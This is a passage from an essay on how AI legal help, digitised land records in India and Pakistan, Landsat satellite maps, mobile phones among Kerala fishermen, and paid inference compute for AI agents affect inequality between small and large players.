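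In the model, the chance of winning when acting alone stays the same, and the evidence so far is consistent with that. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied complaints by people without lawyers in civil rights cases and a mix of cases under other federal laws, and used features of the writing, such as unusually even sentence lengths, to flag those that AI had probably helped write. The flagged complaints had about 37% more legal citations per thousand words than the others. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases and 53.6% of the others, and more of the flagged cases ended before the defendant answered. Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged ones and 8.4% of the others, but there were only 47 flagged cases in this group, with about three wins, so the difference could easily be chance.

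This doesn't show that AI made good cases worse, since people with weak claims may be more likely to turn to AI, perhaps because every lawyer they asked had refused the case. The figures also cover only finished cases, and Cohen-Sasson's dismissals exclude settlements, where plaintiffs without lawyers may do best. Cohen-Sasson points out that if twice as many people sue with the same chance of winning, more people win in total.

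*The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (Colbert, 2026), which draws on experience at a Minneapolis firm that represents defendants, describes longer complaints and more motions that looked increasingly professional "while remaining legally unsound". A defence firm is not a neutral observer, but the higher dismissal rate is consistent with this description. A superhuman adviser would not make such errors and would tell people with hopeless claims not to sue, so it should raise the chance of winning without a lawyer. The district court experiment in Massachusetts suggests that a gap would remain wherever winning depends partly on having someone to appear in court, press the case and negotiate.

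It is also unclear whether the gains go to the poorest people. Plaintiffs who cannot afford the $405 federal filing fee can ask the court to waive it. Among plaintiffs without lawyers, the share with a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% after, so the newcomers seem somewhat better off than those who already went to court alone. Most eviction cases go to state courts, where fees are lower and the rules simpler. Shah and Levy expect larger growth there, but their data are federal.

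### What the side with lawyers gained

AI seems to help people continue a case as well as start one. In cases with an unrepresented party, the average number of entries in the court's record in the first 180 days rose from 16.9 to 23.3 by the second quarter of 2025, according to Shah and Levy. Those entries include the other side's filings and the court's orders. Each motion costs a plaintiff with AI very little, but a company has to pay a lawyer to read and perhaps answer it. Even a weak motion therefore gives the plaintiff some of the credible threat that Galanter thought one-shotters lacked. Law firms have begun to warn their clients about such litigation, for example in ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*.

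The companies can use AI too, which should make those answers cheaper. Both court studies looked for AI in complaints, which plaintiffs write, so they cannot show how often defendants' lawyers used it. Zhang and colleagues, who work for the AI company micro1, provide some indirect evidence from the market for lawyers. The largest American law firms earned 13% more in 2025 although their lawyers billed almost the same hours, so large clients were paying more for each hour. Demand grew faster at cheaper firms, and firms that earn less per lawyer report using AI more thoroughly. Companies can therefore send routine cases to a cheaper firm with good AI tools and keep the expensive one for cases where its judgement and reputation matter.

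AI has not yet let companies do without outside lawyers. The share of privately employed lawyers who work outside the legal industry, mostly for companies, was 28.7% in 2019 and 29.0% in 2024. In an October 2026 test of AI agents on legal work, the best model fully completed only about a quarter of the tasks. An agent that could negotiate and file for its user would affect both sides, but a tenant has one case for it to handle and a landlord may have hundreds.

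Judges' time has not kept pace with the filings. Only Congress can add permanent federal judgeships, and it has done so slowly for decades. By mid-2025, cases with unrepresented parties were producing two and a half times as many record entries per court in their first 180 days as before AI. If judges cannot read everything closely, they may rely more on quick signs of a serious case, such as a lawyer's signature. Free advice would then have made well-written documents common and a lawyer's standing with the court more important.

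## Digitised land records in southern India

American tenants and plaintiffs can at least get their own papers, but until the early 2000s, farmers in Karnataka, a state in southern India, often could not. About 9,000 village accountants, officials who each served three or four villages, kept the land records in handwritten registers closed to the public. The most important record was the Record of Rights, Tenancy and Crops, which shows who owns a plot, who farms it and what grows there. Farmers needed a copy to get a bank loan or to prove ownership.

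Karnataka's Bhoomi programme computerised about 20 million land records, covering 6.7 million farmers. By March 2002, each of the state's 177 subdistricts had a counter where anyone could buy a printout of any plot's record for 15 rupees, then about 33 US cents, by giving the owner's name or the plot number. The state also stopped village accountants from issuing handwritten copies and made the computerised record the only valid one.

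### Faster copies and fewer bribes

In *Bhoomi*, Chawla, the official who ran the programme, describes what farmers dealt with before it. An accountant took 3 to 30 days to provide a copy of a land record and usually wanted a bribe of 100 to 2,000 rupees, or up to 10,000 for wording an entry ambiguously. Recording a sale or an inheritance should have taken about a month but could take one or two years. Some accountants also took farmers' land. According to a press report that Chawla quotes, one accountant in northern Karnataka registered 32 farmers' plots in his own name and sold them all just before Bhoomi began.

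Under the new system, officials had to handle requests in the order they arrived, and a farmer whose request had waited 50 days could take it to another officer. Recorded changes rose from about 550,000 to nearly a million a year. Chawla expected fewer land disputes, which make up more than 70% of court disputes, but gives no figures showing that they fell.

Independent surveys support much of this account. The Public Affairs Council, an organisation in Bangalore, surveyed users in July 2002. Two-thirds of those who had used the old system said they had paid a bribe, compared with 3% of those who used Bhoomi. Under Bhoomi, 72% got their copy in one visit, compared with 5% before. Two-thirds of Bhoomi's users also said they got no receipt for the fee, so staff may have kept some of the money, but few farmers still paid extra.

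Researchers visited all ten subdistricts of Gulbarga, in northern Karnataka, in early 2002 and found that 87% of those who had used the new counters thought they were quicker. But farmers now had to travel to town, which left them with "very limited net savings", according to *Evaluation of Computerisation of Land Records in Karnataka*, The Communication Initiative's summary of the study. In earlier interviews at one centre, 20 of 23 farmers preferred the old system. Chawla attributes this mostly to power cuts in the first months.

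Moneylenders, like the accountant, had power over farmers because they held the only paper, and 15-rupee printouts of the land records took much of that power away. According to Puttappa, a woman quoted by India TV, rich families used to take a poor farmer's land documents as security for a loan and then keep the land, often illegally. Some tricked borrowers who couldn't read into putting their thumbprints on sale papers. The borrowers could not fight back in court because they did not have the records.

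### Larger bribes and errors that stayed

Benjamin, Bhuvaneswari and two colleagues, who did fieldwork around Bangalore between 2003 and 2005, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In a paper also called *Bhoomi*, they found that digitisation had increased corruption and bribes, made land transactions take much longer, and helped very large buyers to "capture vast quantities of land" during a property boom. They blamed the state for moving the records, and control over them, from the villages to higher offices.

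These findings conflict with the surveys less than they appear to. The Public Affairs Council asked mostly about getting a copy of a land record, which a clerk can print in minutes. Benjamin and colleagues studied whole transactions, in which a change of ownership still needed an official's approval. Chawla concedes that officers kept a lot of discretion over such changes. A farmer who used to bribe the village accountant may have had to bribe a more senior official in town instead, who could probably demand more.

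Mistakes in the records gave farmers another reason to visit those offices. The state had copied the old registers without checking them, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Computerisation of Land Records in Karnataka*, an audit covering the years up to March 2007. In the year after the state created the databases, people in seven districts filed 289,489 requests for corrections. In three subdistricts, 53,069 entries gave the area of the plot as zero. Officials replied that such errors came from the old registers and were few compared with 20 million records. Even if so, a farmer with a wrong entry could no longer rely on the older paper that contradicted it. Many of those affected did not ask for a correction because of the bribes and repeated trips involved, according to Raman's *The Rhetoric and Reality of Transparency*.

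The Associated Press (2012) reported that the old disputes had "merely migrated from paper to the database", and that the programme's creator thought it could take 30 more years to sort them out. Some early problems have since eased. By early 2025, 67% of the year's updates to Karnataka's land records were automatic, according to *The Ground Reality* (Sukumaran, 2025), so officials had fewer chances to delay them.

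### How developers used the records

Bhuvaneswari Raman, one of the four researchers who studied Bhoomi, later explained how open records could help the largest buyers. Until the mid-1990s, small developers dominated property in Bangalore. They knew the families in an area and the history of their claims, and used that knowledge to put sites together. Large developers, with money from Indian and foreign investors, wanted bigger connected sites for shopping malls, technology parks and housing. They struggled because, as outsiders, they could not tell who owned what, and lobbied the state to open its records.

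Once the records were digitised, a developer who knew a plot's survey number could look up its legal status without knowing anyone in the village. Raman writes that developers became the main users of the records in Bangalore. At 15 rupees each, the records of 1,000 plots cost 15,000 rupees, or about $330. A company could then pay staff to find which plots adjoined one another and which owners were in difficulty. A farmer with one plot paid 15 rupees and mostly got information they already had.

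Developers looked especially for plots with disputed claims. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plot is worth 300,000 rupees to the farmer and 1,000,000 to a developer who needs it to complete a site. If they bargained on equal terms, they might settle on 650,000. But if the developer learns from the open record that a cousin also claims the plot, it can threaten to buy the cousin's claim and go to court. A farmer who can't pay for a lawsuit may then accept 400,000. The farmer already knew about the cousin, so only the developer gained information from the record. According to Raman, developers used such information together with money, physical force and knowledge of family crises to make owners sell.

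Raman and Bawa (2012), in *Interacting with the state via ICTs*, argue that schemes like these often complicate people's dealings with government. They studied Nemmadi, a related Karnataka scheme that made the records available at internet kiosks closer to the villages. Some people they spoke to thought open records had weakened their position against powerful estate agents.

The state also changed which claims counted. Chawla's team reduced more than 1,500 kinds of land tenure to 256 and credited this for the programme's success, according to LSE's *Property and politics in globalising Bangalore* (2013), a summary of a paper by Raman and Solomon Benjamin. Before Bhoomi, a family could support its claim with an entry in the village council's property book or an agreement on stamped paper that council members had witnessed. Afterwards, courts accepted only the computerised record. This harmed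 people with little power, such as very small farmers, whose claims often rested on the other documents. Distant buyers benefited because they had fewer kinds of claim to check.

Not all information about land became public, however. Developers and technology executives helped to shape Bangalore's 2005 master plan, and Raman describes a firm near Delhi that bought farmland before the city reached it and then lobbied for a road beside its property. Farmers around Bangalore therefore had to bargain with buyers who could read the farmers' records and sometimes knew more about the government's plans. Karnataka is an imperfect example of equal information because some of the developers' advantage came from information that remained secret.

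### Three acres in Marakkanam

Raman's other main case comes from Marakkanam, a small town in the neighbouring state of Tamil Nadu. A man from the Mudaliar caste, which long controlled the town's land and economy, holds about three acres beside a protected forest and has a title in his name. Some Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste order, say that the land was once part of the forest and that he used his caste's influence in the village council to register it. Upper castes dominated the council when it issued the title in the 1970s. Raman does not decide who is right.

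Slee's (2012) essay on open data, *Seeing Like a Geek*, retells this dispute as a result of Tamil Nadu's digitisation of land records, which supposedly left the Dalits' older documents without legal force. But in Raman's own paper, the Dalits were using India's Right to Information Act, which lets citizens demand government documents, to get old survey maps from the Forest Department. The rule that only digital records counted comes from Karnataka.

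The act gave the Dalits a right to information, but officials answered each request evasively and the Dalits did not get the maps. In 2006 the man who held the land allegedly attacked the group's leader to stop the requests. Another local leader then helped the group contact English-language newspapers. The dispute was still going on when Raman wrote about it.

The group already had one useful document, an old village accountant's record that showed the three acres as part of the forest. Its members had obtained it through family ties and contacts in the council. According to Raman, they had not contested the land earlier because they lacked the political power to use what they knew. Dalits had been winning council seats since 1995 and gradually gained enough power to challenge other castes' claims.

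Richer people can use the same act. Raman reports that they have used it to obtain planning documents and then pressed the state to evict slum dwellers in the name of the law. Poor residents used to stop evictions by quietly lobbying politicians, which is harder once someone formally demands that the state enforce its plan. Raman does not want secrecy, and notes that poor people often try to get their homes officially recorded.

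### What the fieldwork can support

Long interviews in villages are a good way to find out how a developer uses a land record, since official statistics don't cover threats, but they are a weak way to measure how much difference the record made. Bangalore was booming, and large developers would presumably have bought a lot of land there anyway. Benjamin and colleagues had no similar area without Bhoomi for comparison, and Karnataka switched its whole system within about two years, which left little time to compare early and late districts. Raman also took part in nearly all the critical research on Karnataka described here, so the papers do not independently confirm one another.

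Andhra Pradesh, which borders Karnataka, allows a better comparison because its government computerised 387 property registration offices one after another between February 1999 and March 2005. *Going digital* (Deininger and Goyal, 2012) uses data from 1995 to 2007 to compare bank lending around offices that had switched with lending around offices that had not. In completely urban areas, lending rose by 10.5% on average. It rose by about 3% in the first year, 5% in the second and 15% after that, according to the World Bank's *Benefits of Land Registry Digitization*. Registered mortgages rose by more than lending, which suggests that some of the loans went to new borrowers.

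In rural areas computerisation had no effect on lending. People there mostly relied on village land records, which the state also computerised but did not keep up to date or link to the registration offices. In an earlier version of the paper, Deininger and Goyal estimated that cutting stamp duty, the tax on registering a property transaction, mattered much more than computerisation. A later Indian scheme, which documented villagers' rights to the land under their houses, increased lending only where the records were digitally linked with banks, according to *Credit impacts of documenting rights to rural habitation land* (2024).

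Computerisation in Andhra Pradesh did not change the number of registered land sales either, which is some evidence that searchable records alone do not cause a surge in buying. But the figures do not show who the buyers were or what they paid, and the developers around Bangalore were searching a different kind of record.

### Poorer landowners in Pakistan

*Digitization and Development* (Beg 2021) is the study closest to the question of who gains. It covers the Pakistani province of Punjab, where about 8,000 village officials kept the paper records of 20 million landowners. Between 2011 and 2015 the province computerised the records and opened 150 service centres, where an owner or tenant could get an official copy within minutes. Beg compared districts by how many of their subdistricts had a centre, using five rounds of household surveys that included about 7,600 landowning households.

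The reform did not change who owned land. Beg also found no effect on the share of rural households that owned any, which would probably have fallen if large buyers had taken over many farms. Landowners became about 6 percentage points more likely to rent out land, in a province where only about 20% did so, and the increase came mostly from poorer households. Beg suggests that poorer owners had been afraid of losing land that somebody else farmed, because they could not easily prove it was theirs. With a secure record, they could rent it out and take up other work, often by starting a business. The land went to more productive farmers, whose farms grew.

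So accessible records seem to have given poorer owners proof they had lacked, which did not depend on an official's goodwill. Larger farmers gained too, because they could rent more land, and Beg does not report whether the income gap between the two groups changed. The results are averages for rural households across a province of 80 million people, so they could hide evictions on the edge of a fast-growing city.

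The same reform shows how families can work around better land records. Daughters in Punjab, Pakistan, have a legal right to inherit land, but relatives could easily persuade a local official to leave them out. The new centres checked heirs' fingerprints or other physical features. The International Growth Centre's *Strengthening women’s property rights in Pakistan brings opportunities* reports that women whose fathers died after the reform were 8.7 percentage points more likely to have inherited land and kept it, from a rate of 12.9% before the reform.

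Early results also suggest that landowning families responded by marrying their daughters younger, more often without the daughters' full consent, and sending them to school less. Fewer women who turned 18 after the reform held a national identity card, perhaps because a family can still disinherit a daughter who isn't in the identity database. The daughters gained a stronger claim to land, but their families still controlled their schooling and marriages.

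### Empowering the empowered

Michael Gurstein, who studied how communities use information technology, used the Bangalore findings in a September 2010 blog post to ask whether open data more generally was "empowering the empowered". Clift (2010), in *Open Data*, sent the post's passage on Bangalore to other campaigners for open government. Gurstein (2010), in *Open Data*, called open data necessary for democracy but insufficient when people lack the money or skills to use it. He wanted the open-data movement to help provide these too, especially to people who were already marginalised, and Gurstein (2011) called this "effective use".

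Gurstein also cited TheyWorkForYou, a British website that lets people follow their members of parliament. Its users were disproportionately male, older, well off and university-educated, and he concluded that the site gave more influence to people who were already influential. The study he quoted also found that 21% of users had not been politically active in the past year, so the site reached some new people.

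Kentaro Toyama, an expert on technology in poor countries, argues more broadly that technology amplifies the capacity and intentions people already have. According to Slee, he says technology tends to increase inequality where literacy and social connections are unequal, since an email account is of little use to somebody with nobody to write to. Taken literally, amplification means that information multiplies resources, so the gap between people grows in absolute terms but not as a ratio.

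The developers around Bangalore fit this claim, as do the Dalits of Marakkanam, who could use an old document only once they had political allies. The intentions of those in charge also mattered. Karnataka could have opened its records and still let courts consider other papers, so part of the harm to small farmers came from a legal decision, not the information.

Toyama's claim fits the accountants and moneylenders less well. They had more capacity than the farmers and certainly meant to use it, but they lost power because their power had depended on keeping the records from other people. The reform in Punjab also helped poorer owners rent out their land.

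Slee's essay, despite its error about Tamil Nadu, accounts for both kinds of result. Free data weakens whoever used to control access to it and raises the value of whatever people need to use it. The second effect is Teece's argument about complementary assets, applied to land records instead of inventions. On this view, the effect on a farmer depends on who previously had the most power over them. In a remote district that was probably the accountant, so an open record helped, but near Bangalore it was more likely the developer, so the same record could do harm. That would explain why the survey in Gulbarga and the fieldwork around the capital gave such different impressions, although no one has tested it. Slee also expected digital data to favour a few big firms, because searching many records costs little more than searching one, but public satellite maps helped smaller firms, so this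 is not a general rule.

A superhuman adviser could also tell farmers what a plot is worth to a developer and suggest that neighbours bargain together. The farmer in the example might then hold out for more than 400,000 rupees. But the adviser would also help the developer find the owners least able to wait, and it could not tell the farmer about a new road that officials and developers had agreed on in private.

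## Satellite maps and mobile phones: when shared information narrowed gaps

Open land records favoured the large developers around Bangalore, who had the money and staff to use them. Mining companies also differ in money and staff, but when satellite pictures of most of the world's land went on sale in the 1970s, small companies' gold finds grew faster than large companies'. Fishermen in Kerala, on India's south-western coast, also gained when mobile phones let them compare prices from their boats.

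### Looking for gold with pictures meant for farming

NASA launched the first Landsat satellite in 1972, mainly to help agriculture. Each picture showed a square of land 185 kilometres across, and a government data centre in South Dakota sold copies to buyers from any country for about $10 to $50. Geologists soon found long faults in the Earth's crust in the pictures that nobody had mapped. Gold often lies along such faults, so a company could use the pictures to decide where to look more closely.

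Nagaraj (2015), in *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, studied whether Landsat satellite pictures led to more gold discoveries. Other things, such as the price of gold, also changed after 1972, so he compared regions that got clear pictures at different times. The satellites' tape recorders often broke down, and a picture with more than 30% cloud was almost useless to geologists. Some regions therefore had a clear picture in 1972, others waited for years, and a few still had none in 1990. Officials said they kept mining companies out of planning the missions because NASA did not want to seem to favour a few firms.

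Nagaraj divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica and Greenland, into 9,493 blocks of one picture each, and matched them with 740 significant gold discoveries from 1950 to 1990. The effect of a picture is then a difference between two changes:

effect = (change in the yearly chance of a discovery in blocks that got a clear picture) − (change over the same years in blocks still waiting for one)

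Comparing each block with its own past removes the effect of permanent differences between blocks, such as their geology. A rise in the gold price doesn't distort the comparison because it affects both groups.

A clear picture raised a block's chance of a discovery by about 0.16 percentage points a year. Nagaraj calls this almost a doubling, because the average chance over the whole period was 0.19%, but it was a tripling of the chance before 1972, which was about 0.08%. The rise began about seven years after the picture arrived, which is roughly how long exploration takes, and the two groups of blocks had developed alike until then. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. At least half of the blocks had a clear picture within the first year, and a second method, based on how cloudy each region usually is, gave an estimate more than six times as large, though Nagaraj suspects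 that this method may have been unsuitable.

### The small companies' share

The industry calls a company a "junior" if it has little or no income from mines and raises money from investors to explore. Nagaraj counted all others as "seniors", including state-owned companies.

| | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a discovery per block per year before Landsat | 0.008% | 0.069% |
| Increase after a clear picture, in percentage points | 0.04 | 0.12 |

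The seniors made three-quarters of the extra discoveries, but the juniors had started from a much lower rate. The juniors' increase was more than five times their old rate, while the seniors' was 1.7 times theirs. The final version of the study, *The Private Impact of Public Data*, puts the juniors' share of discoveries at about 10% before and 25% after. In the table, however, 25% is the juniors' share of the extra discoveries, and adding these to the old rates gives them about 20% of the total. Either way, the relative gap narrowed a lot. Seniors had made nearly nine discoveries for each one by a junior, and now made about four. The absolute gap grew, as it did for the two investors who started with 100 and 10.

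Large companies had often paid for their own aerial surveys, while small ones relied on public information and their founders' knowledge. Nagaraj points out in *The Private Impact of Public Information* that small companies also face higher costs per project, so they need better odds to make a project worthwhile. In an invented example, a discovery is worth 100 and every site has a 10% chance of one, so exploring a site is worth 10 on average before costs. If exploring costs a large company 5 and a small one 15, only the large company explores. Now suppose a satellite picture shows that one site in five has a 20% chance and the rest 7.5%. The small company can explore the promising sites and make an average of 5 on each. The large company still explores every site, so the picture is worth nothing to it. In reality, large companies gained too, presumably because they could not explore everywhere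 and the pictures helped them choose.

Juniors are small, but they can raise money from investors to explore, and they spend part of it on contractors. Early prospecting costs about $2 million per project per year and advanced exploration about $5 million. Building a mine can cost more than $1.5 billion, so a junior that finds gold usually needs a richer partner or buyer, who can claim some of the profit. This is an example of Teece's point about complementary assets. Schodde (2004), in *Discovery Performance of the Western World Gold Industry*, estimates that from 1985 to 2003 juniors accounted for 30 to 40% of exploration spending and found 34% of the major deposits but only 25% of the economic value.

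Easier access to Landsat satellite images also seems to have led to more research and disproportionately helped scientists with fewer resources, according to Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan in *Improving Data Access Democratizes and Diversifies Science*.

### Where the small companies did not gain

The pictures helped less in places with weak laws, and there they widened the gap between juniors and seniors instead of narrowing it. Nagaraj used a 2014 survey in which mining managers rated 122 countries and provinces on matters such as property rights, taxes and the legal system. In the best-rated third, discoveries rose by 15 times the old rate for juniors and 6.6 times for seniors. In the worst-rated third, they rose by 0.6 times the old rate for seniors, but juniors seemed to find less than before.

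Nagaraj tentatively suggests that juniors may have moved their search to places with better laws. That would make sense, because a junior may own little besides its claim to a deposit, and investors will not pay for drilling if a government can cancel the claim. A large company can spread that risk over several countries, and a state-owned one has less to fear from its own government. However, the survey is a rough measure of conditions in the 1970s and 1980s, because it took place decades after the discoveries and only 485 of about 4,200 managers answered.

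### Sardines that nobody bought

*The Digital Provide* (Jensen, 2007) reports a survey of 300 sardine-fishing crews, carried out every Tuesday between 1996 and 2001 at 15 beach markets in northern Kerala. The markets were about 15 kilometres apart and closed at around eight in the morning. Fish spoils quickly and fuel is expensive, so a boat could visit only one market a day. Before phones arrived, every crew in the survey sold in its local market.

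On 14 January 1997, eleven crews at Badagara found no buyers and threw their fish into the sea. At two markets within 15 kilometres, sardines sold for almost 10 rupees (about 28 US cents) a kilogram, and 27 buyers were about to go home without fish. After fuel costs, an average boat could have earned up to 3,400 rupees more by going to one of those markets.

Phone companies built towers along the coast in three stages, in January 1997, July 1998 and May 2000, so Jensen could compare regions with and without phones, much as Nagaraj compared blocks. The signal reached 20 to 25 kilometres out to sea. Within weeks of phones reaching a region, the price differences between its markets shrank, while they hardly changed in regions still waiting. The standard deviation of prices across a region's markets fell from between 62 and 69% of the average price to 14% or less. The share of crews that failed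 to sell their catch fell from between 5 and 8% to zero, and about a third of crews now sold outside their local market.

Fishermen's profits rose by 133 rupees a day on average, or about 9%, and the retail price of sardines fell by about 4%. Fishermen and buyers could both gain because people ate fish that had previously gone to waste. Some crews lost on particular days. A crew with a poor catch used to get a high price when the whole area had caught little, but now boats came in from elsewhere and lowered the price.

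Larger boats bought phones first, since they had more fish to sell and could better afford a handset, which cost up to $100. Boats with phones gained 184 rupees a day. Boats without phones gained 97, because the larger boats went elsewhere when the local market was full. Jensen does not report what each group earned beforehand, so it is unclear whether the relative gap between them narrowed. It would have narrowed if the boats with phones had been earning more than 1.9 times as much as the others. The gap between crews who happened to land at a good market and those who landed at a bad one clearly narrowed.

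### Going back to the beach

*On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists* (Srinivasan and Burrell, 2015) draws on 2012 interviews with 80 people in Kerala's fishing industry, many of them at Chaliyam, one of the markets in Jensen's survey. By then a handset could cost as little as 700 rupees, about $13, and every boat carried one. People in the industry had nearly equal access to price information, but it was still more useful to some of them than to others.

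Prices mattered most to owners of ring-seine boats, which surround whole shoals with a net. Each boat had a crew of 45 to 50 and cost about $107,000 to $134,000 with its equipment. The owners borrowed from investors at several landing places, and each investor had the right to auction the catch there for a commission. An owner could phone them and choose the best market. Gillnet boats, with a crew of four or five, cost about $11,000 to $18,000, usually had one investor and mostly sold at Chaliyam. One gillnet owner had sold elsewhere only five or six times in a year, when the crew happened to fish nearer another market.

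Boat size also matters because of fuel. In Jensen's example, a 30-kilometre trip costs 450 rupees, so a boat carrying 300 kilograms gains if the price at the destination is more than 1.5 rupees a kilogram higher. A small boat that carries 100 kilograms and burns half as much fuel needs a difference of more than 2.25 rupees. After phones spread, the average difference between the highest and lowest price in a region was only 1.2 to 2.6 rupees, so longer trips rarely paid for small boats.

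Srinivasan and Burrell also found crews who could sell only to their lenders, and buyers who agreed to keep prices low. Jensen had written that such arrangements could stop better information from helping, but that fishermen in the region reported none. Both accounts may be right, since they are eleven years apart and the arrangements did not restrict every crew. A third of the crews in the earlier survey could evidently sell where they liked.

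Part of that freedom came from political work. Traders had long lent boat owners money and then bought their catch at whatever price the traders chose. From the 1980s, unions and cooperatives organised the fishers, and some offered loans and hired auctioneers to get them a better price. Srinivasan and Burrell argue that the gains in Kerala required both this political work and phones. They do not dispute that phones brought prices closer together, but they stress that the people they met also valued phones for other reasons, such as calling for help at sea, and that crews sometimes preferred an early rest to a better price. The southern coast also differs from the north, because its steep sea floor and rough surf rule out the large boats.

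Steyn (2016), in *A Critique of the Claims about Mobile Phones and Kerala Fisherman*, goes much further and rejects the method as well as the conclusions. One complaint is that Jensen measured prices only between 7:30 and 8:00, although some markets sell fish at 11:00 or later. But Steyn saw those later sales in 2014, and in the late 1990s most beach markets closed by eight. Jensen had also repeated the analysis using the widest price differences at any time of the morning, with nearly the same result. Steyn's stronger objection is that people have generalised from sardines in a few districts to the whole developing world. Jensen had expected the largest gains for goods that spoil, such as milk, fruit and fish, and warned that bad roads could prevent them. He has apparently not replied to the critics in print.

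### Why the gaps could narrow

The crews at Badagara had boats, nets and fish, and lacked only the knowledge that there were buyers up the coast. To act on it, they needed enough fuel to travel 15 kilometres. The junior exploration firms lacked more, but they could raise money from investors and hire surveyors, so a cheap satellite image of the right place was enough to get them started. The milk seller in Kenya, by contrast, could not find a reliable supplier.

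The fishermen and the juniors could also gain without taking much from anyone else, because the extra fish would have gone to waste and the gold had not yet been found. Only one company can claim a particular deposit, so gold exploration is partly a contest, but the seniors' discoveries increased as well. Near Bangalore, the land already had owners, and most of what a developer saved on the price was a loss to the farmer.

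Mining companies need a fair court system but cannot buy one, and a single gillnet crew could not have broken the traders' hold on credit. Information helped small players where others had already established fair courts or broken that hold. Elsewhere, it mostly helped those who could manage without these conditions.

Unclaimed gains may also run out. The average size of major gold discoveries fell from 7.7 million ounces in 2010–19 to 4.4 million in 2020–24 (S&P Global, 2025). This does not prove that the easy gold is gone, because companies have also become more cautious, spending only 19% of their exploration budgets on early-stage work in 2024, compared with 50% in the mid-1990s. Junior companies have since lacked money rather than access to maps. When high interest rates drew investors towards bonds, the juniors' gold budgets fell by 21% and their share of spending dropped to 33%, the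 lowest in four years (S&P Global, 2024).

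## Buying longer reasoning and stronger agents

A user who pays for more computing power can get better answers from the same AI model, and can also pay for agents to act on them. By contrast, any company that bought a Landsat picture of a region got the same picture, however much money it had.

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp and colleagues divide the differences that agents could create into availability, quality and quantity. Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all, which depends on price, law, language and skill. Quality covers how well an agent reasons, how quickly and reliably it works, which outside tools it can use and how it tends to behave. A pushy agent, for example, may do well in negotiations and badly in customer service. Quantity is how many agents someone can run at once. Sharp and colleagues compare running many agents to directing a workforce, and expect agents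 to increasingly negotiate and bid against each other for their owners.

They think that reasoning and tool use will matter most for inequality, and tool use decides whether a system can act or only advise. The two may not spread together, because falling prices could make good reasoning cheap while a few companies still control which systems an agent can reach. For example, an agent without access to a booking site could find the cheapest flight but not book it.

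Many websites keep agents out, often without telling the user, according to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026). Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times restrict automated access in their terms of service. A US court has issued a preliminary injunction in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, and the emerging standard is that an agent needs permission from the platform as well as the user. Pattison and colleagues want a strong presumption that people may delegate to an agent whatever they are entitled to do themselves. Without it, a landlord that runs the website where tenants report repairs could admit its own agents and block the tenants'.

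People with few alternatives are also likely to depend more on their agents, as Sharp and colleagues point out, so a failure hurts them more. Access to Claude Fable 5, a leading model, broke down for a time, and Anthropic apologised to customers, according to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. An outage like this would do more harm to a tenant with a hearing that morning, who can't wait for the service to return, than to a company with its own lawyers.

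### Paying for more attempts

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model. A model writes its output in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes computing power to produce. A reasoning model writes many intermediate tokens before it answers. A user can therefore spend more by letting the model reason longer or try the same problem many times.

If the attempts are independent of each other, and someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

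chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and n is the number of attempts. If p is 1%, 100 attempts succeed 63% of the time and 500 attempts succeed 99% of the time. Two people can thus consult the same model about the same problem, and the one who can pay for 500 attempts will almost certainly get the answer, while the one who can pay for ten probably won't.

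How much the extra money helps depends on how hard the problem is:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance with 10 attempts | Chance with 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 5% |

A budget 50 times as large makes little difference on the easiest problem, but it makes the richer user almost 50 times as likely to succeed on the hardest. Money therefore buys the largest relative advantage on problems that the model can barely solve. The search for a new drug may be one of these, but a dispute over a leak presumably is not.

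The formula also assumes that somebody can check the answers. Checking is easy for a mathematical proof that a computer can verify, or for a program that comes with tests. If nobody can check, picking one of 100 answers at random is right 1% of the time, the same as a single attempt. Choosing the most common answer helps only if the right answer comes up more often than any wrong one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt is right 60% of the time. The majority of 101 attempts is then right about 98% of the time. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, so paying for more attempts makes the result worse.

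Even a good check can let mistakes through. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If one attempt in 100 is right, about half of the accepted answers are wrong, and making more attempts does not change that proportion.

Attempts by the same model also tend to fail in the same way. Suppose the model can never solve half of a set of problems because it misunderstands something, and solves each of the others 2% of the time. Its average is still 1% per attempt, but 100 attempts succeed 43% of the time instead of 63%, and more attempts can never raise that above 50%. Sharp and colleagues cite research that found steeply diminishing returns from adding nearly identical agents. Agents that differ in their models, tools or assigned roles add more, and several limited ones can outperform a single better one. A user with little money might therefore do well with a few cheap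 but varied agents, although a richer user could vary theirs too.

Much of what the tenant needs to know is hard to check in advance, such as whether a judge will believe a witness. The company could ask the adviser 500 times and get 500 similar estimates. In this kind of dispute, extra computing power may help the company less than its staff or its empty flats do.

### One model at five levels of effort

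Users of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can choose from five levels of reasoning effort. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the model at each level on the same tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and published the results in *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Effort | Score | Minutes per task | Tokens written during all the tests (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
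| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 10.3 |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 18.2 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 | 32.3 |
| Maximum | 57 | 19.2 | 54.3 |

Artificial Analysis found that the average task cost $1.42 at low effort and $6.24 at maximum effort, so the richer user would pay 4.4 times as much for 14 more points. Medium effort gives nine of those points for less than twice as many tokens as low effort, and going from medium to maximum takes three times as many tokens for the other five. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the same pattern, with performance typically leveling off as a model gets more time to reason.

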